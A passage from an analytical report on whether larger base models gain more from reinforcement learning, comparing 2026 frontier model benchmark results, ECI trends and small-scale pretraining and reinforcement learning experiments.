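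If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026, well within Millidge's year. But the open models had caught up only with closed models from before the jump. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the larger gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag might be longer for gains that need a much larger base than for ordinary progress.

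Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, provided a later test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed it jointly, the second organisation being the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results, with safeguards switched off for the American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
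| ExploitBench, tasks with a full exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, only 100 days after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. That result supported Millidge's prediction, but the exploit development results did not. Mythos Preview had shown 9.9 of the 16 abilities in ExploitBench, or 62%. If Kimi K3's percentage counts the same abilities, its score was about half that, close to Opus 4.8's 34%.

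The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, as a US government adviser had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such data would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. If this is right, Kimi K3 shows that a model can be strong at general programming without being strong at exploits, which supports Millidge's view over Anthropic's. But a weaker base model could produce the same pattern, and the allegation is not evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

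He predicted that *existing* open bases would be good enough, so an open model that fully matched Mythos Preview would prove only part of his claim if its developer had also moved to a larger base. The cleanest test would be to train a base released before April 2026 heavily on hacking and compare the result with Mythos Preview on exploit development. The July evaluations compared finished models, whose developers had changed much more than the hacking training.

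### The base model of GPT-5.5

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes the model, code-named Spud, as OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5". Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.5* also says that OpenAI reported a new base model. In the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that larger models are often slower but that GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's speed per token. This hints that GPT-5.5 is larger, but doesn't give its size.

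OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*). He told Kantrowitz (2026) that it was "a beginning point" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud"*). He also described it as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The article suggests that OpenAI might build a series of reasoning models on GPT-5.5, as it did on GPT-4o.

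OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, double the GPT-5.4 prices of $2.50 and $15. It said customers would pay less overall for most work because the new model used fewer tokens.

Nesov inferred from the price that GPT-5.5 was about the size of Claude Opus, since Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25, while Mythos Preview cost five times as much. He also thought OpenAI had probably not obtained enough of Nvidia's GB200 racks to train a model of Opus's size by reinforcement learning until late 2025, and he expected it to wait for the next generation of racks before releasing anything as large as Mythos Preview. The price is weak evidence, as it was for o1, but the price and hardware arguments together make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was as large as Mythos Preview.

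He also thought that GPT-4.5 was probably about the same size as GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI might have reused GPT-4.5's pretraining. Such reuse would conflict with the reports that the base was fully retrained. If his size estimate is right, GPT-5.5 was roughly the model that the forecasters had been waiting for since February 2025, with a base as large as GPT-4.5's and modern reasoning training.

### When OpenAI finished pretraining it

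Reports conflict on how long OpenAI spent on that reasoning training. An article of 24 March, 30 days before the release, stated that Spud had recently finished pretraining. But on 11 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was using its Abilene data centre to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. The research firm SemiAnalysis later claimed that the work at Abilene was reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI had finished pretraining before 11 March, possibly months before.

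Nesov at first thought the dates were too close together for Spud and GPT-5.5 to be the same model, and suspected that a larger model was still to come. He dropped the idea when Brockman confirmed that they were the same.

How long OpenAI had for reasoning training affects what one can conclude from GPT-5.5's scores. If it had only a few weeks, GPT-5.5 was an early version, and later models on the same base could improve quickly. If it had several months, the gain over GPT-5.4 is a fairer measure of how much the new base helped. Nesov left open the possibility that OpenAI had not yet used its full budget for reinforcement learning.

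### How much GPT-5.5 improved

Epoch AI scores the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the ECI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. The trend of 14 to 15 points a year would add about two points in that time.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 156.2 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Pro | 157.9 | 161.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

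The standard version gained less than half a month on the trend, and the Pro version a little over a month. Neither gain is a step change, and both are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In April, Epoch AI listed a score of 160 for an OpenAI model released on the same day as GPT-5.4. That is about four points above the standard GPT-5.4's score in the table and about two above the Pro version's. Revisions to the index can therefore change a score by about as much as a new release does.

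The individual benchmarks OpenAI published, listed in Mint's *GPT-5.5 launched*, also show a smaller step than Anthropic's. The last column repeats the figures for Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Failures eliminated | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 31% | 48% |
| OSWorld | 75.0% | 78.7% | 15% | 25% |
| CyberGym | 79.0% | 81.8% | 13% | 48% |
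| GPQA Diamond | 92.8% | 93.6% | 11% | 37% |
| BrowseComp | 82.7% | 84.4% | 10% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 2% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 on every test, but each gain was smaller than Mythos Preview's gain over its own predecessor. The scores understate GPT-5.5's improvement, because it also used fewer tokens. Mythos Preview's predecessor was also weaker than GPT-5.4 on several of these tests, which left more room to improve. On CyberGym, GPT-5.4 was already only four points behind Mythos Preview.

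AISI counts the gains from GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. If GPT-5.5 was no larger than Opus, a large gain in hacking ability did not require a base model as large as Mythos Preview's, which would partly support Millidge. But Epoch AI's cyber index put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of trend and Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, so Mythos Preview's extra size may explain the difference.

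GPT-5.5 Pro's general capability score of 161.3 falls within the range of 160.4 to 161.5 that outsiders estimated for Mythos Preview. OpenAI reached that level 16 days after Anthropic, but with a version that uses more computation on each question. At $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, it was also more expensive than Mythos Preview. Longer thinking seems to have given OpenAI some of the capability that Anthropic got from a larger base model.

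### Why two models cannot separate the causes

The larger price increase came with the larger jump, as one would expect if size mattered. If price tracks pretraining compute, OpenAI doubled its compute, and the Llama 3.1 comparisons would predict a gain of about 1.4 to 3.2 points for GPT-5.5. The new base added at most 3.4 points, if OpenAI would have made no progress on the old base in those seven weeks, and as little as 0.4 points if progress on the old base would have kept up with the trend. GPT-5.5's gain, like Mythos Preview's, is therefore compatible with the usual gain from a larger base.

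Both gains also have many other possible explanations. Each company changed the size of its base model, its data, its training methods and its reinforcement learning between models, and published a score only for the finished model. Size could account for four points of Anthropic's 5.8-point gain and better training for 1.8, or the reverse.

If the changes reinforce each other, the gain can't be divided neatly between them, even with a complete list of causes. Suppose a larger base alone would have added three points and better reinforcement learning alone one point, but the two together added six. The remaining two points come from the combination and can't be credited to either change alone. The original forecast was about this combined effect.

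A smaller model trained in the same way as Mythos Preview would help isolate the effect of size. The closest public model is Opus 4.8, which scored little more than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But Anthropic had good reason to leave any training on cyberattacks out of a model it sold to the public, so the gap could just as easily be due to training as to size.

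## Experiments up to July 2026 that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Commercial models differ from their predecessors in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, but researchers who train small models themselves can change fewer things at a time. Four such studies, published between October 2025 and July 2026, found that better pretraining raises a model's performance after reinforcement learning. They gave mixed evidence on whether larger models also gain more from reinforcement learning, and none found a sudden jump in performance at a particular size.

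The claim that reasoning training "works better" on a larger base can mean three different things. This invented example separates them:

| | Before training | After 1,000 steps | Final score | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller base | 20% | 36% | 40% | 20 points |
| Larger base that only ends higher | 30% | 46% | 50% | 20 points |
| Larger base that also learns faster | 30% | 49% | 50% | 20 points |
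| Larger base that also gains more | 30% | 54% | 60% | 30 points |

MiloSal's forecast of a sharp jump fits the last row best. Faster learning makes training cheaper, but it doesn't raise the final score if the developer trains both models until they stop improving. If the developer stops early, faster learning can look like a larger gain.

### Final level

How a score rises as reinforcement learning continues was the subject of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

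R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B is about 2 in one of the team's fits, so most of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute, from 10% of the gain at a third of M to 90% at three times M. The curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a developer could keep improving the model for longer by adding harder problems.

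The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They applied the same method to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed that model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

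This is direct evidence that a larger model has a higher ceiling, but it compares only two models, which differ in architecture and perhaps in pretraining data as well as in size. The training method also affects the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method, while repeated runs of the final version varied by about 0.02. A company with a better method could therefore get a higher score from the same base model.

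In the final version of the method, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped Scout, so a developer can't assume that a method tuned on a small model will be good enough for a larger one. This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that the cost of experiments discouraged OpenAI from giving GPT-4.5 reasoning training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, compared many more base models by using chess instead of language. They pretrained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, using up to 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on examples that listed several possible lines of play and chose one, which gave it a simple form of written-out reasoning. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it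 found every move of the solution. Their main analysis covers 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

The team's law predicts the share of puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP. When C is 10²⁰, at the top of the range studied, the second term is zero and f(L) is the score. The fitted function is

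f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

Another fitted curve gives the score before reinforcement learning. For three example losses, the two curves give the following results on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | After 10²⁰ FLOP of it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

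The loss falls by 0.05 with each row, but the final score rises by 5 points the first time and by 10 the second. Steady progress in pretraining can therefore look like an acceleration on a benchmark that is still hard for the models.

Loss ranked the models' final scores almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10²⁰. It predicted their scores before reinforcement learning less precisely. If the same is true of language models, we may learn less about a new base model from its plain chat version than from its eventual reasoning version.

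Longer pretraining can lower loss without a larger model. Shen and colleagues could train their 20-million-parameter models long enough to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader set of puzzles. The models with longer pretraining had higher ceilings.

### Speed of learning

The second part of the chess law, g(N, T), is the number of points a model gains each time reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold. In the fit, this slope is linear in the logarithm of pretraining tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, although the paper's abstract describes the slope as roughly linear in the tokens themselves. The team refitted the law four times, leaving out a different model size each time. In these fits, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

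Suppose one model has a loss of 0.55 and gains 3 points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A second model of the same size trains on ten times as many tokens and reaches a loss of 0.50. Its slope would be about 4.7 points. The starting slope and the fall in loss are invented, while the rest follows from the fitted law:

| Reinforcement learning compute | First model | Second model | Difference |
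|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 8.2% | 14.8% | 6.6 points |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 11.2% | 19.5% | 8.3 points |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14.2% | 24.2% | 10.0 points |

The second model gains more from the same increase in reinforcement learning, so pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other here. But the effect is gradual. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 1.7 points to the second model's lead, and most of its lead at 10²⁰ FLOP already existed at 10¹⁸.

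The steeper slope may also depend on where each model is on its S-shaped learning curve, which rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. If a stronger base starts closer to the middle, it will seem to learn faster over a short run even if its whole curve has the same shape as a weaker model's. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had lower slopes because they had almost stopped improving. Shen and colleagues therefore present the relation only as a trend within the range they studied.

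They found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They saved 14 versions of it after pretraining on 10 to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a mathematical collection. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with longer pretraining scored higher on 500 held-out problems and improved faster. All 14 had the same number of parameters, so the experiment is evidence that more pretraining helps, but it doesn't test whether a larger network does.

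Scout's sixfold saving in compute could come from a higher starting score, so it is not necessarily stronger evidence that size speeds up learning. Suppose the smaller model rises from 30% towards a ceiling of 60%, and the larger one rises from 44% towards 74% at the same speed. With B equal to 2, the smaller model reaches 59% at six times M. The larger one reaches 59% at M, a sixth of the compute, although it neither learns faster nor gains more. The main text of Khatri and colleagues' paper does not report the starting scores needed to rule this out.

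### Size of the gain

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of model size and pretraining data separately in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained three language models from scratch, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved during pretraining, and measured the improvement on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The compute figures below are estimates based on the usual approximation.

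| Model | Pretraining data | Pretraining compute | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50 billion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Baseline |
| 4 billion parameters | The same 50 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | No larger |
| 1 billion parameters | The same mix plus 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics | 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Substantially larger |

The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from reinforcement learning. The extra mathematics increased that gain and required far less additional compute than the larger model did. Slow learning is unlikely to explain why the larger model gained no more, since the team continued reinforcement learning until the scores stopped rising.

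This result is compatible with the chess law, in which better-pretrained models improve more. One reason is that the chess slope depends mainly on the amount of pretraining data, and the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models were pretrained on the same text. By the chess figures, four times as many parameters would add only 0.2 to 0.8 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Those figures can't carry over exactly to MATH, but an effect that small would be hard to see.

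The 4-billion-parameter model also had only 12.5 training tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one. A common rule for efficient pretraining is about 20 tokens per parameter. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested a larger model without the additional data that larger models usually get. The forecasts were generally about larger pretraining runs, in which the developer can increase both model size and data.

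However, the extra mathematics probably helped more because of its content, since the amount of data can't explain the benefit. Ten billion more tokens is an increase of only 20%, which would raise the slope by about 0.1 points under the chess law. About a fifth of the original mix was mathematics, so the addition roughly doubled the mathematical text. Some of it was worked solutions to MATH-style problems, which may have prepared the model for this test in particular. Better results on MATH therefore don't show that the extra data would make reinforcement learning more effective in other subjects.

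Whether better base models gain more from reinforcement learning also depends on how the gain is measured. In the chess example, the gain rises from 5 to 14 points as the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50. But reinforcement learning slightly more than doubles the score in every row, and it multiplies the odds of solving a puzzle (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.5, 2.5 and 2.8.

Odds are more useful here because the ECI uses the same kind of S-shaped curve. On a given benchmark, multiplying the odds by a fixed factor corresponds to adding a fixed number of ECI points. Measured this way, reinforcement learning adds almost as much capability to the weakest base in the example as to the strongest, so the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning are nearly additive. The curve for scores before reinforcement learning fits the data only loosely, so the small rise from 2.5 to 2.8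 could be an error in the fit.

The evidence for the three claims is therefore uneven:

| Study | A larger base ends higher | It learns faster | It gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Yes, through lower loss | Slightly, and more with additional data | Yes in points, little difference in odds |
| Bansal and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Not the main comparison | No |
| Khatri and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Unclear without starting scores | Unclear without starting scores |

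### When reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A larger base model could still gain more if it let developers train on harder problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied which problems a model can learn from. They trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems and controlled the difficulty by changing the number of operations in the solution. Because they wrote all the training data, they knew exactly what each model had seen.

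In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, each on a different range of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the results.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt scores but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, reinforcement learning increased the share solved within 128 attempts by as much as 42% when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations. Practice problems that were too easy or too hard did not consistently increase it.

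Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability beyond the base model only when pretraining has not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but occasionally succeeds. They recommend choosing problems that the model gets wrong on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and replacing them as it improves.

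A better base model would move that edge towards harder problems. Bansal and colleagues used the same problems for their 1-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models, as a controlled comparison requires, so they did not test whether the larger model could have gained more from harder ones. A company training a new flagship model would normally choose problems to suit it.

Fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning also affects the result. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the model solved more grade-school problems within 32 attempts than it had before. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the number solved. In the chess study, which also used fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning barely changed the larger models' success within 16 attempts.

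Shen and colleagues tracked how reinforcement learning changed the probability of individual chess moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The new successes and failures partly cancelled out, so the share of puzzles solved within many attempts could stay flat even though the model had learned to find moves it rarely chose before.

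### Thresholds

None of these experiments shows a jump at a particular model size. Only the chess study's main analysis compares more than two sizes, and it finds that one smooth law describes models from 20 to 680 million parameters. Shen and colleagues also tested the law on sizes they had not used to fit it. The 32-million-parameter model was within half a point of the predicted level, and the 410-million-parameter model was 2 to 3 points above it. When they predicted the 680-million-parameter model from the smaller ones, the typical error was almost 5 points, about three times as large as for the other sizes. The law becomes less reliable beyond the sizes used to fit it, but the errors are not evidence of a break.

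Changes are sharper around the minimum amount of relevant pretraining a model needs for reinforcement learning to work at all. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave word problems a new setting, with different objects and relationships but the same arithmetic. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the new setting when simple problems in that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

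Bansal and colleagues saw something similar early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, their 1-billion-parameter model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 18%. But some runs with a different random seed barely improved. This instability had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek's early failures with its smallest models may have had a similar cause.

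A threshold of this kind could produce a jump in one skill. If a larger pretraining run contains enough rare material about a subject, or lets the model occasionally succeed at a task it had always failed, reinforcement learning has something to reward. This is one way exploit development could have improved much more than other skills in Claude Mythos Preview. But different skills would cross their thresholds at different times, so an average over many benchmarks could still rise smoothly. A developer could also add the missing material without enlarging the model. In a test with equal total compute, Zhang and colleagues used part of one model's compute to continue pretraining it on problems close to those used for reinforcement learning. That model did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one that had received only reinforcement learning.

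### From small models to the frontier

The chess models in the main sweep used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is almost eight million times higher, and even the 4-billion-parameter language model used about 400,000 times less compute than Grok 4. No fitted curve is trustworthy over a gap this large. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both the S-shaped law and a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. Both fitted existing results very well, but in mathematics their predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used in those results, and they were less reliable for programming and planning.

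Results from chess may also exaggerate the importance of data. Shen and colleagues compared how pretraining loss falls with model size and data in chess and in language. The effect of model size was similar, but the exponent for data was more than twice as large in chess. Their chess models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world. Factual knowledge was one of the clearest gains from GPT-4.5's larger base. An experiment on chess puzzles can't measure that gain, or how much it helps a reasoning model do research or work on a large software project.

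The results are more useful for choosing between explanations than for predicting scores. They make it plausible that a frontier model with lower pretraining loss would perform better after reasoning training, and that developers would benefit from scaling up both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the chess study, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model, which still left most of the compute for pretraining.

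These experiments support a forecast of a sudden general jump much less strongly. A more direct test would compare a smaller model with one that has both a larger network and more pretraining data. It would train each model on problems at the edge of its own ability and continue reinforcement learning until both stopped improving. Developers may have run such tests on models much closer to the frontier, but none had published a full set of results by July 2026.

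## June to December 2026: whether later large models repeated the jump

Anthropic and OpenAI released several more large models between June and December 2026. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September scored close to the existing trend, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above it in November. Anthropic's internal scores suggest its models had been improving faster for a year. METR, which reviewed the company's data, thought most of the current acceleration came from AI helping with research, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

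### Mythos-level capability at a lower price

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, which has some of those filters removed. Anthropic told them to expect a model "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases.

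The price changed much more than the capability. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Nesov had expected these prices, but not until the end of the year. More efficient hardware or a smaller model trained partly on Mythos Preview's outputs could explain the cut. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model, so it is uncertain whether Fable 5 was a second test of a base as large as Mythos Preview's.

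Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 162.5 on the ECI, one to two points above the range that outsiders had estimated for Mythos Preview. The usual trend would have added 2.4 points in the nine weeks between the two announcements. Fable 5 therefore stayed about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, with no further jump.

Most users had no access to Mythos Preview, so they first noticed the improvement in June. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described "a step change" in his own work, because Fable 5 could help with things he had not thought worth asking earlier models. His experience is good evidence that Fable 5 was useful for new tasks. But he was comparing it with models like Opus 4.8, so his experience doesn't show that progress had sped up since April.

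### How quickly Opus caught up

Anthropic's cheaper Opus models soon matched much of this performance. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in late July, Anthropic judged the model's ability in AI research comparable to Mythos 5's. Opus 5 also did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on automated biology tests.

Opus 5 did worse when Anthropic gave it a longer project. The company asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target while ignoring a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its attempts. In one, it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but they suggest that short tests missed some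 of Mythos 5's advantage.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after Fable 5.1. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page compares the two models on 14 benchmarks. Opus 5.5 was ahead on 13, though on three of those Anthropic ran it without safeguards and used Mythos 5.1 in place of Fable 5.1. The remaining benchmark has two scoring methods, and each model led on one.

Fable 5.2 regained the lead in November. The last column below shows how much of Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 had already been achieved by Opus 5.5.

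| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Share already achieved by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, programming | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 78% |
| OSWorld 2.1, operating a computer | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 64% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 56% |
| FrontierSWE v2, programming | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 44% |
| RoboDojo Sim, simulated robotics | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% | 32% |
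| Terminal-Bench Science, research tasks | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 28% |
| Remote Labor Index, remote work | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 15% |

The Opus line seems to be no more than a few months behind Fable and Mythos on everyday programming and computer use. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and knowledge work, and reserved Fable and Mythos for harder technical tasks. The gap was much wider on remote-work projects, robotics and research.

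Opus 5 arrived three and a half months after Mythos Preview, so on many tasks the larger tier's advantage lasted about that long. But the larger models may have helped the smaller ones catch up. If Anthropic trained Opus on outputs from Mythos, the same progress would have taken longer without a large base model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It doesn't give the model's parameter count or the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

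The number of chips gives only a rough estimate of training compute. Suppose 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. They would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times GPT-4's training compute and nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The duration and efficiency are assumptions, so the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The higher price also hints at a larger model, but price is as weak evidence of size here as it was for o1.

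Astra scored 167 on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored between 161.3 and 161.7 in April, depending on the edition of the index, so OpenAI gained 5.3 to 5.7 points in 133 days. The trend of 14 to 15 points a year would have added 5.1 to 5.5 points over the same period, which means OpenAI did little more than keep pace with it.

The individual scores on OpenAI's page vary much more. This selection compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

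| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science, research tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 points |
| SRE-Bench, working out what compiled software does | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 points |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 points |
| DeepSWE, programming | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 points |
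| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 points |

GPQA scores had little room left to improve, but scores on the last two tests had plenty. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, which could have produced large gains on some tasks and almost none on others, whereas a larger base model would normally produce more even gains.

Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, found almost no overall difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, according to OpenAI's page, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. An index reflects gains only on the tests it includes, and it hardly changes if most of those tests are nearly saturated or measure skills that didn't change.

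### Why ARC-AGI-3 rose so much faster

Results on ARC-AGI-3 looked very different. In this benchmark, a model explores unfamiliar, game-like environments and must work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

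Scores on a benchmark with a steep slope can rise this quickly while general capability improves at the usual rate. Astra is about 12 ECI points above Opus 4.6. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21, so a 12-point gain would raise a model's score from 0.5% to only about 6%. Reaching 62.7% would require a slope of almost 0.5, more than twice that of ARC-AGI-1.

That slope is plausible. On a curve with that slope, Opus 5's 30.2% in July would correspond to an ECI score of about 164, less than a point above the trend for that date. ARC-AGI-3 may have been far too hard for every model in March and within reach of the best ones by summer.

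Scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems followed a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% and Opus 4.5 at less than 10%. Fable 5 therefore scored close to 90%, although its ECI score was only about 12 points higher than Opus 4.5's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this explanation less well, because it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 although Artificial Analysis's index rated it almost level with Astra. Unless that index badly understates Astra's general improvement, something more specific must have changed as well, possibly memory. OpenAI's programming software lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, whereas previous models relied on repeated summaries that could leave out important details.

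Using a harness with OpenAI's methods for managing context raised Astra's score by 37 points, to 99.9%, with the same weights. OpenAI says that it changed two settings to match real use and did not aim the changes at ARC-AGI-3. The higher score is a fair measure of what a customer could get from the whole system, but it does not measure how much a larger base model contributed.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and the public index

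Up to Astra, the public index had shown no clear break from the trend. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. The table compares the three record-setting models with a line that rises 14 points a year and passes through 159.2 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend line | Distance above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
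| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 161.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 164.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | about 168 | about 6 |

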